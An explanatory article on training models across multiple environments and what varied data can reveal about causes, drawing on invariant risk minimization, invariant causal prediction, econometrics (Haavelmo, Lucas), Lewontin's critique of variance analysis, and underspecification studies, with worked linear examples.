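# Training Across Many Environments: What Varied Data Reveals About Causes, and What It Leaves Hidden

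## What does it mean to train across environments?

Training across environments means fitting one model to data from several settings that differ from each other, such as several hospitals, countries or years. An *environment* is a setting that produces data with its own probability distribution; many papers call it a "domain". A relation that holds in one setting may fail in another, and comparing several settings gives researchers some chance of distinguishing lasting relations from local ones. If a factor never changes within a setting, researchers can learn its effect only from data collected elsewhere.

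Neither reason applies in the usual theory of machine learning, which assumes that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from a single distribution. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give the standard guarantee that, with high probability, the error on future examples exceeds the training error by at most an amount that shrinks as the number of training examples grows relative to the model's flexibility. The guarantee does not hold if future examples come from a different distribution. Testing a model on such examples is called *out-of-distribution* testing.

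### A photograph and its causes

The stock example is a program that sorts photographs of cows from photographs of camels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a version in which most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green pictures "cow" and beige pictures "camel", but it then mislabels a cow at the beach.

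Real systems fail in the same way as the one in this thought experiment. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to a commercial recognition service. For a cow in an alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water and seashore but not cow. They then measured the effect using pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by passing animals. They trained a network on 13,553 pictures from ten places in the American Southwest. It named the wrong animal in 19.06% of pictures taken at the same places on other days, and in 41.04% of pictures from nine new places. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but a gap remained. The mix of species was similar in the old and new places, and Beery and colleagues think it probably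 does not explain the gap. *WildIng* (2026), a recent model for wildlife images, uses these pictures and others from the African savanna to test for shifts between regions.

A *causal graph* has one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the cow example, the textbook chapter *Generalization, geometry, and causality* uses the graph pasture → cow → the cow's appearance in the photo. Cows graze in pastures, so a pasture makes a cow more likely, and the cow's presence puts its shape in the photo.

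Each node has a *mechanism*, the rule that produces the variable from its direct causes, including its noise. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write this as Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ is the set of direct causes (the "parents" in the graph) and Uᵢ is the noise. An *intervention* changes one or more mechanisms from outside and leaves the others as they were. In the textbook chapter, a farmer leads the cow back to its stable. The farmer now decides whether there is a cow, regardless of the pasture. The rule from cow to photo is unchanged, so the photo shows grass and no cow. Two countries where cattle graze in different places share this graph but differ in one mechanism, so they are two environments.

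### Pooling the data or keeping the labels

Suppose that 80% of the photographed cows in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the figures that Arjovsky and colleagues use. *Pooled training*, which papers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), mixes all the pictures and minimises the average error. With equal numbers from each country, 85% of the cows in the combined set stand on grass, and nothing in that set shows that the percentage differed between countries. The alternative is to keep each picture labelled by country and look for relations that are the same in both.

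In the talk *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, Bottou argues for keeping the labels: "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" People gather data at different times and places and with different biases, then shuffle the records and treat them as independent draws from one source. The shuffling destroys information. His example is a program that detects phone calls in still photographs. The program relies on whether a person is near a phone, because most photographs of people near phones show calls. Films have the same bias, but they also contain frames from just before and just after the call, so the link between being near a phone and calling differs in strength. This difference can be detected only by someone who knows which pictures came from films.

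Pooling can also help. Beery and colleagues point out that the large public image collections contain the work of many photographers, which lets a learning algorithm average over their styles and over irrelevant clutter. Keeping the labels does not help by itself. They adapted a method that uses the location labels during training, and it did not improve on their baseline.

A small numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what pooling loses. The target is Y, with one cause, X₁, and one effect, X₂:

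X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)
Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)
X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

In one environment σ² is 10 and in the other it is 20. The best linear prediction of Y from both features gives X₁ a weight of 0.09 and X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Pooling equal amounts of data from both gives weights of 0.06 and 0.94, which predict the pooled data well but hide the difference between environments. Fitting each environment separately shows that these weights change, whereas a prediction from X₁ alone has a weight of exactly 1 in both. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine an intervention that sets X₂ to a million. The pooled predictor is then off by nearly a million, while predictions from X₁ alone do not change. They therefore judge a predictor f by its largest error Rᵉ(f) over every environment e under consideration, including those that supplied no training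 data.

### Three things that can differ

What a comparison can show depends on which mechanisms differ between the environments.

The distribution of the inputs may change, as when one photographer visits more beaches than another. If the probabilities of the target given the inputs stay the same, statisticians call this *covariate shift*. Such a shift can fail to distinguish causes from effects. Suppose that only the spread of X₁ varies in the example above, and the variance of the noise in Y is fixed at 1. The best prediction from both features then gives each a weight of one half in every environment, so X₂ looks as dependable as X₁. (In the original example, the weights changed because σ² also set the noise in Y.) *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) states the condition for covariate shift by adding the environment to the graph as a node. When some features are effects of the target,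 no arrow may run from that node to those effects. Changes in the inputs matter most for *latent variables*, which affect the data but are not recorded. Whether one can recover them depends on how much their own distributions or mechanisms change while the way they affect the data stays fixed.

The mechanism that produces the target may change between environments. In a country where farmers graze cattle on the shore, for example, the rule from landscape to cow is different. If Y ← X₁ became Y ← 2X₁ plus noise, a model that kept the old weight on X₁ would predict Y wrongly, even though X₁ is the true cause. Invariant causal prediction, a method for finding causes among measured variables, assumes that the mechanism stays the same. Whether stable predictors are worth having in hospitals, banks and schools depends largely on how often the mechanism changes there.

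The mechanisms that produce other features from the target may also change. For example, when a camera switches to infrared at night, the same cow looks different in the picture. In the numerical example, adding noise to X₂ lowers its weight but doesn't change the prediction from X₁ alone, so comparing environments immediately reveals that X₂'s relation to the target is unstable. Training a neural network to keep only stable features depends on this kind of variation, because training doesn't penalize the network for using a feature whose relation to the target stays the same in every training environment.

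An effect can be a more stable predictor than a cause. The shape in the photo is an effect of the cow and predicts it reliably, while the pasture is a cause of the cow and does not. Schölkopf and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, distinguished learning problems by whether they predict effects from causes or causes from effects. A rule that predicts an effect from its cause should still hold when the cause becomes more or less common, as *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) explains for language data. A rule that predicts a cause from its effects need not. Yet Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, recalls finding that machine-learning classifiers more often infer a cause from its effects. A feature is *spurious* if it predicts the target in training but its relation to the target changes elsewhere. Which features are spurious depends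 on which mechanisms change, and so does whether a system that copes with every change must have learned the causes.

### Worlds to act in

In reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, "environment" also means the world in which the agent acts, such as a game or a simulated kitchen. The distribution of the data from such a world depends on its rules, the task, and how the agent chooses actions. One world can therefore provide many environments in the statistical sense.

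The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment by its rules: which states and actions exist, how the environment responds to an action, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. Goals and starting positions belong to the task. Adding attempts or tasks doesn't change the rules, but Zhang and colleagues note that papers on language-model agents use "environment scaling" for adding attempts, tasks or environments. Two environments with different program code are the same for the agent's learning if they give it the same observations and feedback whatever it tries.

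A developer could generate a thousand kitchens for a simulated robot, putting the cups in a new place each time but keeping the friction between gripper and cup the same. The mechanism of gripping would then never change, and the robot's data would contain nothing about how a greasy cup behaves. For agents and robots, the number of worlds is therefore a poor measure of how varied the training is unless one also knows which of the worlds' rules differ.

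### Autonomy and the Lucas critique

Economists ran into the same problem long before machine learning researchers did, because they can rarely experiment and must learn from whatever variation happens to occur. *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (Haavelmo, 1944) distinguishes a factor's *potential influence*, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its *factual influence*, which is how much of the outcome's variation in a given set of data comes from the factor. A factor that did not vary in the data, like friction in the thousand kitchens, has no factual influence, however large its potential influence.

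From there Haavelmo came to the *autonomy* of a relation, a term he took, along with many of the ideas, from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can find a very accurate relation between throttle pressure and top speed. That relation is good enough for driving, but it doesn't explain the engine, and it may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have far more autonomy, because each describes one part of the car regardless of what happens in the others.

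Haavelmo made this precise with a system of equations, one for each part of an economy. Solving the system expresses some variables in terms of the rest, and the solved equations fit the data exactly as well as the originals. If one original equation is replaced with another, the other originals still hold by definition, but any of the solved equations may no longer hold. Replacing one equation while keeping the others is close to the modern definition of an intervention.

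Haavelmo's banking example shows how a fitted relation can mislead. In the model, prices fall when the bank rate is above the "normal" rate, the one at which firms borrow exactly what households save. Suppose that for some years banks raise their rate whenever lending runs ahead of saving. The interest rate and the price level then rise and fall together. This relation is perfectly regular but useless for working out what a different interest policy would do. Haavelmo saw no formal method for deciding which relations were autonomous. He thought it took factual knowledge and called it an art. Methods that compare environments are an attempt to replace part of that art with a statistical test.

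Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, applied the argument to the large forecasting models of his day. Economists estimated such a model from past data and then simulated alternative policies while holding its parameters fixed. Lucas objected that the parameters summarise decisions by people who take account of the policy they expect, so the parameters change when the policy changes.

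The apparent trade-off between inflation and output is an example. In a simplified economy, sellers see their own prices but not the general price level, and they produce more when their price is higher than they expected. Output then exceeds its trend by b × (inflation − expected inflation), where b is positive. While expected inflation holds steady, higher inflation reliably goes with higher output in the data. But if a government raises inflation permanently, expected inflation rises by the same amount and output stays on its trend.

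The errors can be large. Lucas reworked an estimate of a tax credit's effect on investment that had assumed the credit was permanent. If firms instead know that the credit is typically absent for five years and then available for one, they invest while it lasts, and the estimated effect is about 4.5 times as large. He expected a somewhat lower figure under more realistic delays.

Lucas granted that the models' short-term forecasts were good and likely to improve, but he denied that this was any evidence about their simulations of new policies. In today's terms, a model's success on data from the old distribution does not show that it will work out of distribution.

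His examples also complicate the idea of an intervention that leaves other mechanisms alone. A new tax rule that seems to change only one equation also changes the equations for firms and households, because they respond to it. In his model of consumption, households spend a fixed share of the income they expect over the long run. This deeper rule still holds after a policy change that households understand in advance, but the formula that predicts their spending from past incomes does not. Haavelmo had allowed for this when he called autonomy relative, since any system of relations might itself follow from a more basic one that withstands more kinds of change.

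## Why can one environment not show which relations are causal?

Data from a single environment have two limitations. First, several causal graphs can produce exactly the same distribution, so even unlimited data cannot show which of them is correct. Second, if a factor has the same value in every record, its effect is indistinguishable from a constant. Small linear examples are enough to show both limitations.

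### Different graphs, same data

Two systems with opposite causal directions can produce data with the same distribution. In the first system, X causes Y. X follows N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = X + N(0, 1). The variance of Y is 2, and the covariance of X and Y is 1. In the second system, Y causes X. Y follows N(0, 2), and X = 0.5Y + N(0, 0.5). The variance of X is 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. All the means are 0, so the two systems have the same means, variances and covariance, which completely determine a Gaussian distribution.

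A third system also matches, and in it neither variable affects the other. Both depend on a latent variable L drawn from N(0, 1), with X = 0.8L + N(0, 0.36) and Y = 1.25L + N(0, 0.4375).

Models that give the same distribution are *observationally equivalent*. These three give different distributions only when someone intervenes. If an experimenter sets X to 3, the average of Y rises to 3 in the first and stays at 0 in the other two.

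With three or more variables, the data can rule out some graphs, because different graphs can imply different independences. But Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* that methods using only observational data cannot in general tell apart graphs in the same *Markov equivalence class*, the set of graphs that imply the same independences. They imagine an alien, Alice, who knows nothing about cows and camels except 1,000 labelled pictures, 90% of which show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. However intelligent she is, she cannot work out that the background does not determine the animal.

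### What the ambiguity costs a predictor

Take the numerical example from Arjovsky and colleagues, set both of its variances to 1, and add an adjustable coefficient g to the rule for the effect:

X₁ ← N(0, 1)
Y ← X₁ + U, with U from N(0, 1)
X₂ ← g·Y + V, with V from N(0, 1)

Suppose that g = 1 throughout training. As in the covariate-shift example, the best predictor then gives each feature a weight of one half. Its errors and those of X₁ alone are:

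Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = (U − V)/2, with mean squared error (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5
Y − X₁ = U, with mean squared error 1.0

Any test on fresh data from the same environment favours the first predictor, since using the effect halves the error.

Now let g change while the predictor stays as it was. Substituting X₂ = g(X₁ + U) + V gives

Y − (X₁ + X₂)/2 = ½[(1 − g)X₁ + (2 − g)U − V]
mean squared error = ¼[(1 − g)² + (2 − g)² + 1]

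At g = −1, this error is ¼(4 + 9 + 1) = 3.5, which is worse than the error of 2 from always guessing 0. Predicting from X₁ alone still gives an error of 1.0.

The mixed predictor still beats X₁ alone whenever g is between about 0.38 and 2.62, and at g = 1.5 its error falls to 0.375. Whether to use X₂ therefore depends on how much g may change, and data collected at g = 1 contain no information about that.

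They do not even show that X₂ is the effect. The following system has exactly the same distribution as the one above with g = 1:

X₂ ← N(0, 3)
Y ← ⅔X₂ + N(0, ⅔)
X₁ ← ½Y + N(0, ½)

X₂ is now the cause, and X₁ is the feature whose relation to Y might change. The predictor ⅔X₂ still works if the mechanism that generates X₁ changes. An analyst can rule out a graph in which X₁ and X₂ are unrelated causes of Y, because the two features are correlated, but this does not show which one is safe to use.

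*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) defines a set of features as invariant if the best linear weights and the resulting error are the same in every environment. With one environment there is nothing to compare, so every set is invariant, including the empty set. A second environment with g = −1 would rule out both sets that contain X₂.

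### A factor that never varies

The second failure has nothing to do with the direction of arrows. Suppose that Y has another cause, W:

Y ← X₁ + 2W + U

Suppose also that W = 1 in every training record. Then Y = 2 + X₁ + U, and a regression of Y on X₁ gives a slope of 1, a mean squared error of 1 and an intercept of 2, which includes the effect of W.

Recording W does not help, because W is always 1. An analyst who suspects that W affects Y can fit Y = X₁ + aW + b, but the predictions depend only on the sum a + b. The true values are a = 2 and b = 0, but a = 0 and b = 2, which give W no effect, fit equally well, and so do a = 10 and b = −8. These models all assign the same probability to every record, so no test on the data can tell them apart.

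Then W falls to 0. Y is now X₁ + U, but the regression still predicts X₁ + 2, so its mean squared error rises from 1 to 1 + 2² = 5. If the true value of a had been 10, the error would have risen to 101, and if it had been 0, the error would have stayed at 1. W raised Y by 2 in every training record, but the records would be identical if a constant had added the 2 instead, so the effect of W cannot be detected until W changes.

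More data of the same kind would make the estimates of the slope and of a + b more precise but would give no information about a. More environments do not help either if they all share W = 1. A hundred hospitals could differ in the spread of X₁ and in the value of g, and each would still give Y = 2 + X₁ + U. That relation would pass any test of invariance across the hundred but would fail in any hospital where W is 0. The coin's position played the same role as W for agents trained on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level.

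In this case the spurious feature helps. With g = 1 and W = 1 in training, the best predictor from both features is 1 + (X₁ + X₂)/2. When W falls to 0, X₂ falls along with Y, so the error rises only from 0.5 to 1.5. Dropping X₂ protects a predictor against changes in g but makes it more sensitive to changes in W.

A mechanism that never changes can also prevent us from telling which of two recorded variables is a true cause. Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb give an example with three environments, in which X₁ and X₃ are the true causes of Y and X₂ is a cause of X₃. One environment has no intervention, one has an intervention on X₁, and one has an intervention on X₂. No environment changes how X₃ is produced from X₂, so X₂ can stand in for X₃, and the pair X₁ and X₂ is as invariant as the true causes. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, study a linear Gaussian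 model much like the running example. They find cases in which the invariant features can't be determined from any number of environments with the same distribution, but can be determined from environments that differ.

### Causes that explain no variance

Geneticists had this argument in the 1970s, during a dispute over the inheritance of IQ. The analysis of variance divides a trait's variation in a population into parts due to genes, to surroundings, and to the interaction of the two. Lewontin (1974, reprinted 2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, objected to researchers treating these parts as measures of causal importance.

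That reading mistakes what Haavelmo called factual influence for potential influence. In the running example, the variance of Y is Var(X₁) + 4Var(W) + Var(U) if W varies independently of the rest. When W is always 1, it explains none of this variance. When W is 0 in half the records and 1 in the other half, Var(W) is ¼ and W explains a third of the variance, although its coefficient is 2 in both populations.

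Lewontin pointed out that the genetic variance of a trait may be small either because genes have little effect on it or because everyone in the population carries the same versions of genes that affect it strongly. The analysis of variance cannot distinguish these possibilities, although he noted that geneticists usually want to know which one holds. Likewise, surroundings may account for little of the variance because they hardly vary or because the organisms are insensitive to them. A trait can even have a heritability of 1.0, meaning that genes account for all of its variation, and still change completely after a simple change in surroundings. Lewontin remarked that inborn errors of metabolism could never be treated if this were impossible.

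He wanted researchers to study the *norm of reaction* instead, a table of the trait for each genotype in each environment. He plotted one from Dobzhansky and Spassky's measurements of how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. Many of the curves cross, so which of two genotypes survives better can depend on the temperature, and an experiment at 21 °C alone could not show this.

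Lewontin allowed one exception. If the effects of genes and surroundings add up, the differences between genotypes are the same everywhere, so an analysis of one population does estimate a general relation. But even with additive effects, the effect of a factor that stays constant cannot be estimated. The effects in the running example are additive, and the coefficient of W still cannot be recovered because W does not vary.

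Later readers discuss other parts of the paper. *Diversity and its causes*, a review of Lewontin's work, discusses which mix of genotypes and environments an analyst should use if the answer depends on the mix: an even one, one chosen to suit the research question, or the one that history produced. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, argues that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate effects from measurable factors, which hides how hard it is to identify the factors behind observed differences in a trait. That criticism of the examples is fair, but it doesn't refute the point about constant factors.

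Epidemiologists had the same problem when they looked for the causes of disease. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, argued that if everyone in a population is equally exposed to a necessary cause, studies that compare sick people with healthy people will miss it and find only signs of individual susceptibility. Marmot (2001), in *Economic and social determinants of disease*, illustrates this with a population in which everyone has smoked the same amount. A study of that population would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. To detect it, researchers might compare that population with one that smokes little.

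Even a cause that varies can explain little of the variance. Marmot reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the individual variation in lung cancer mortality. Yet 95% of the lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Most smokers did not die of the disease, so knowing that someone smoked was a poor guide to whether they would.

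### Equal scores, different models

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This causes trouble when those predictors behave differently on other data.

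The mixed predictor fails at g = −1 for a different reason. The lowest training error requires X₂, so every well-trained model has the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues considered problems where a model could predict well without the spurious feature, as it could if an animal's shape were always clear in the photograph. So few of the training pictures show cows on beaches that a model that relies on grass scores about as well as one that relies on shape. Which of the two models training produces may depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the network's random starting weights.

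D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people I changes at the rate βI(S/N) − I/D, where β is the transmission rate, D is how long a person stays infectious, and S/N is the share of the population still susceptible. Early on, S/N stays close to 1, so it corresponds to W. Infections then grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 per day and D = 10 days, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. But infections eventually peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so its equations were correct, and they still found pairs of parameters that fitted the early data identically but gave peaks orders of magnitude apart.

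For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, that differed only in the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same version, already trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. They used ImageNet, a common benchmark of labelled photographs, to train the ResNet-50 copies and fine-tune the BiT copies. They then ran *stress tests* on pictures with artificial damage and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

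| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones. But the average copy also lost 56 percentage points on pixelated pictures, far more than the 2.4-point spread between copies. Underspecification accounts for the differences between copies, but most of the drop was common to all of them.

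In a test closer to practical use, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, using photographs from four types of camera. The copies' accuracy varied more on a fifth type than on the standard test set. Two copies' probabilities were similarly reliable for the four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability for the fifth.

The problem also appears in linear models. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so a model that predicts eye pressure from genes can use one in place of another with almost no change in accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 such models from mostly British data. The models' accuracy on other British people was only weakly related to their accuracy on people the study classed as non-British, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

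In a language experiment, researchers trained the model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out what a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they differed much more in how far they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy barely predicted this correlation.

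These models all date from 2020 or earlier, and the spread may be larger or smaller in current ones. Using a larger model and more training data did not eliminate the spread then, since the BiT copies also diverged.

### Can assumptions settle the matter?

However, a learner always brings assumptions to the data, and with the right ones, a single environment is sometimes enough to show which relations are causal.

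The Gaussian example at the start was a special case. If X and the noise in Y are instead uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the error in predicting Y from X has the same spread whatever X is. The best prediction of X from Y is still 0.5Y, but the spread of its error now depends on Y. When Y is 0, X may be anywhere from −1 to 1, and when Y is 2, X must be exactly 1. If an analyst assumes that the true mechanism is linear and that its noise is independent of the cause, only the direction from X to Y fits.

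Gu and colleagues describe a family of methods that work this way by assuming that the mechanism from cause to effect has a simple known form and that its inverse does not. Their method normally compares environments, but it can sometimes identify the right variables from a single environment if the user supplies such an assumption.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independent noise. A backward mechanism whose noise shrinks as Y moves away from 0 would produce the same uniform data, and an analyst rejects it only because it looks contrived. The data can refute the assumption, for instance if neither direction leaves independent noise, but cannot prove it. The closer the noise is to Gaussian, the more data it takes to compare the two directions. Knowing that X₂ is an effect of Y also does not reveal whether g will change.

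A learner can also use built-in preferences to choose between models that fit equally well. Suppose an analyst records W, fits Y = X₁ + aW + b, and penalises large coefficients, as many standard methods do. Minimising a² + b² subject to a + b = 2 gives a = b = 1. When W falls to 0, this model predicts X₁ + 1, and its error is 2 instead of 5. But if W had no effect, the same preference would raise the error from 1 to 2. Whether the preference helps therefore depends on W's effect, which the training data cannot show.

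When equally accurate models rely on different features, preferring the model with sounder features does not raise the training error. D'Amour and colleagues find this encouraging, because developers may be able to steer models towards such features without losing ordinary accuracy. In the running example, the preference would have to be stronger, because giving up X₂ doubles the training error.

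Neither non-Gaussian noise nor a preference for simple mechanisms reveals the effect of a factor that never varied. Learning that effect requires knowledge from outside the data. Epidemic forecasters, for example, supplement case counts with studies of how the virus develops in patients, which narrow down D, and surveys of how often people meet, which narrow down β.

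## How does comparing environments reveal causes among measured variables?

A second environment can distinguish between the two systems that produced identical data, one in which X causes Y and one in which Y causes X. Suppose X is the cause. In the second environment, the variance of X is 4 instead of 1, while Y is still X plus noise of variance 1. The slope of Y on X is 1 in both environments. The slope of X on Y is the covariance divided by the variance of Y, so it changes from 1/2 = 0.5 to 4/5 = 0.8.

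An analyst who assumes X is the cause can explain both datasets with one change, a wider spread of X. An analyst who assumes Y is the cause needs two changes, a rise in the variance of Y from 2 to 5 and a different rule for producing X from Y. The data are consistent with both accounts. To reject the second, the analyst has to assume something about which mechanisms can change between environments, and methods that find causes by comparing environments differ mainly in what they assume.

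### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. It takes one target Y and looks for its direct causes among the recorded features. The main version assumes that some set of features S* predicts Y through a linear formula

Y = μ + Σ γⱼXⱼ + ε

in which the coefficients and the distribution of the noise ε are the same in every environment, and ε is independent of the features in S*. Everything else may differ. The direct causes of Y satisfy this assumption if no intervention acts on Y itself and no latent variable affects both Y and its causes. The analyst does not need to know what changed between the environments, only which records came from which.

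The procedure tests every subset of the features, including the empty one. For each subset, it regresses Y on those features and checks whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same across environments. It rejects the subset if they differ by more than chance would explain. Finally, it returns the features that appear in every subset it did not reject.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most 5%, the returned features are all true causes with probability at least 95%. This is because if the test accepts S*, the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*, so a false claim requires the test to reject S*. The procedure may run thousands of other tests without weakening this guarantee, because none of them can cause a false claim on its own. But a procedure that always returned nothing would have the same guarantee, so this one's usefulness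 depends on how often it returns something.

In the running example, X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂ with coefficient g. The table gives the regression weights and mean squared error for each subset, first with g = 1 and then in two versions of a second environment.

| Features used | g = 1, Var(X₁) = 1 | g = 0.5, Var(X₁) = 1 | g = 0.5, Var(X₁) = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error 2 | error 2 | error 5 |
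| X₁ | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 | weight 1, error 1 |
| X₂ | weight 0.67, error 0.67 | weight 0.67, error 1.33 | weight 1.11, error 2.22 |
| X₁ and X₂ | weights 0.5 and 0.5, error 0.5 | weights 0.8 and 0.4, error 0.8 | weights 0.8 and 0.4, error 0.8 |

Suppose that only g changes, from 1 to 0.5. The test rejects both subsets that contain X₂. The weight of X₂ alone is the same at both values of g, so the test rejects {X₂} only because the error changes. {X₁} passes, but so does the empty set, because Y has the same distribution in both environments. These two subsets have no feature in common, so the method returns nothing. The distribution of X₁ did not change, so the comparison provides no evidence that X₁ affects Y.

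Now let the variance of X₁ also rise to 4 in the second environment. The variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, so the test rejects the empty set. Only {X₁} remains, and the method returns X₁.

When only g changes, pooled training on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives weights of 2/3 for X₁ and 4/9 for X₂. The average training error is 0.67, compared with 1.0 for X₁ alone. At g = −1 the error rises to 2.89, which is somewhat better than the 3.5 of the predictor trained only at g = 1 but worse than always guessing 0.

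Taking the intersection also handles the covariate shift that made X₂ look as dependable as X₁. If the variance of X₁ rises to 4 and g stays at 1, both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass, and their intersection is {X₁}. A rule that picked the passing subset with the lowest error would include X₂ here, although X₂ is not a cause. When only g changes, the same rule would correctly pick {X₁}, while the intersection is empty. In their paper on mixed-integer programming, Zhang and colleagues treat recovering all the causes as a separate task from recovering some of them with a limit on false claims. Only the first task requires environments that differ enough to rule out every wrong subset.

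### Which differences are enough

For linear Gaussian systems, Peters and colleagues prove that unlimited data reveal every direct cause of Y if each feature is the only target of an intervention in at least one environment. The intervention may fix the feature at a value other than its usual mean or change the spread of its noise. Adding just one environment to the first is also enough if the noise of each feature changes in it by its own random factor. A single intervention on one cause, X₀, is enough for almost all values of the coefficients if every other cause of Y also directly affects X₀. Changing g amounts to intervening on an effect of Y, which only rules out that effect as a cause.

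The condition about the usual mean is needed because effects can cancel. Peters and colleagues give a system with Y = X₂ + X₃ + noise and X₃ = −X₂ + noise, in which the noise terms of X₂ and X₃ have the same distribution. Fixing either X₂ or X₃ at its mean of 0 leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. The empty set therefore passes, and experiments on both true causes identify neither of them.

Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes that unlimited data would reveal, as long as the assumption holds in all of them. Merging environments can shrink that set, but it gives each test more records. An analyst with a single dataset can also split it into environments, provided that the splitting variable is neither Y nor one of its effects. Peters and colleagues did this with 4,739 American school pupils, dividing them by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and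 asking what determined whether they later earned a bachelor's degree. Of the 8,192 subsets of 13 attributes, 1,565 passed. At the 90% confidence level, test scores had a positive effect and having a father without a college degree had a negative one. The analysis assumes that distance from a college does not directly affect the outcome, which is debatable because pupils who live nearby can save money by staying at home. There was also no experiment to check the results against.

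### A test on yeast genes

Biology allows a better check, because geneticists can delete a gene and see what happens. Peters and colleagues used a yeast dataset from Kemmeren and others that measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. To predict whether gene A affects gene B, they left out any deletion of B, because it changes B's own mechanism. They also held out a third of the deletion strains, including the one without A, which they used to test the prediction. They counted a predicted effect as correct if B's activity in that strain was below the 1st or above the 99th percentile of its activity in the ordinary samples. About 9.2% of all gene pairs meet this criterion.

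The method made eight predictions that could be checked, and six were correct. Four other methods, two based on causal graphs and two on correlations, each got at most two right among their eight highest-ranked pairs. Random guessing would get more than four right less than once in a thousand tries.

The result depends on the settings. With a different way of preselecting candidate genes, 5 of 8 predictions were correct. When Peters and colleagues accepted models that fitted the data less well, 9 of 21 and 8 of 17 were correct. All of these rates are far above 9.2%.

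However, two of the eight claims failed, even though the significance level was strict enough that the chance of even one false claim would be at most 1% if the assumptions held. Peters and colleagues mention noise in the test measurement, latent variables and side effects of the deletions as possible reasons. The method also made very few claims, given that several hundred thousand of the about nine million pairs meet the criterion, though many of those effects must be indirect.

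The method was similarly cautious in simulations. Across 100 kinds of linear system, its rate of false claims stayed at or below 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. But it was the best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100, while a method that relies on non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

### Searching too many subsets

With p features there are 2ᵖ subsets, so 13 features give 8,192 and 40 give about a trillion. The procedure can stop early if the empty set passes, since it then identifies no causes, but it must test every subset before it can identify any. For the yeast data, Peters and colleagues preselected ten candidates for each target and tested subsets of at most three, which leaves 176 subsets per target. The preselection may discard a true cause, which then acts as a latent variable.

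Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, replace the tests with probabilities. Their method, Bayesian invariant prediction, starts from a prior probability for each subset and multiplies it, for every record, by the ratio

(probability of y given the subset's features, fitted to all environments together) / (the same probability, fitted to the record's own environment)

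If the subset is invariant, the two fits agree and the ratio is 1. Otherwise, the joint fit is worse on average, and the product shrinks as records accumulate. Wu and colleagues prove that if only one subset is invariant, the probability concentrates on the true subset, and that it concentrates faster when the environments differ more.

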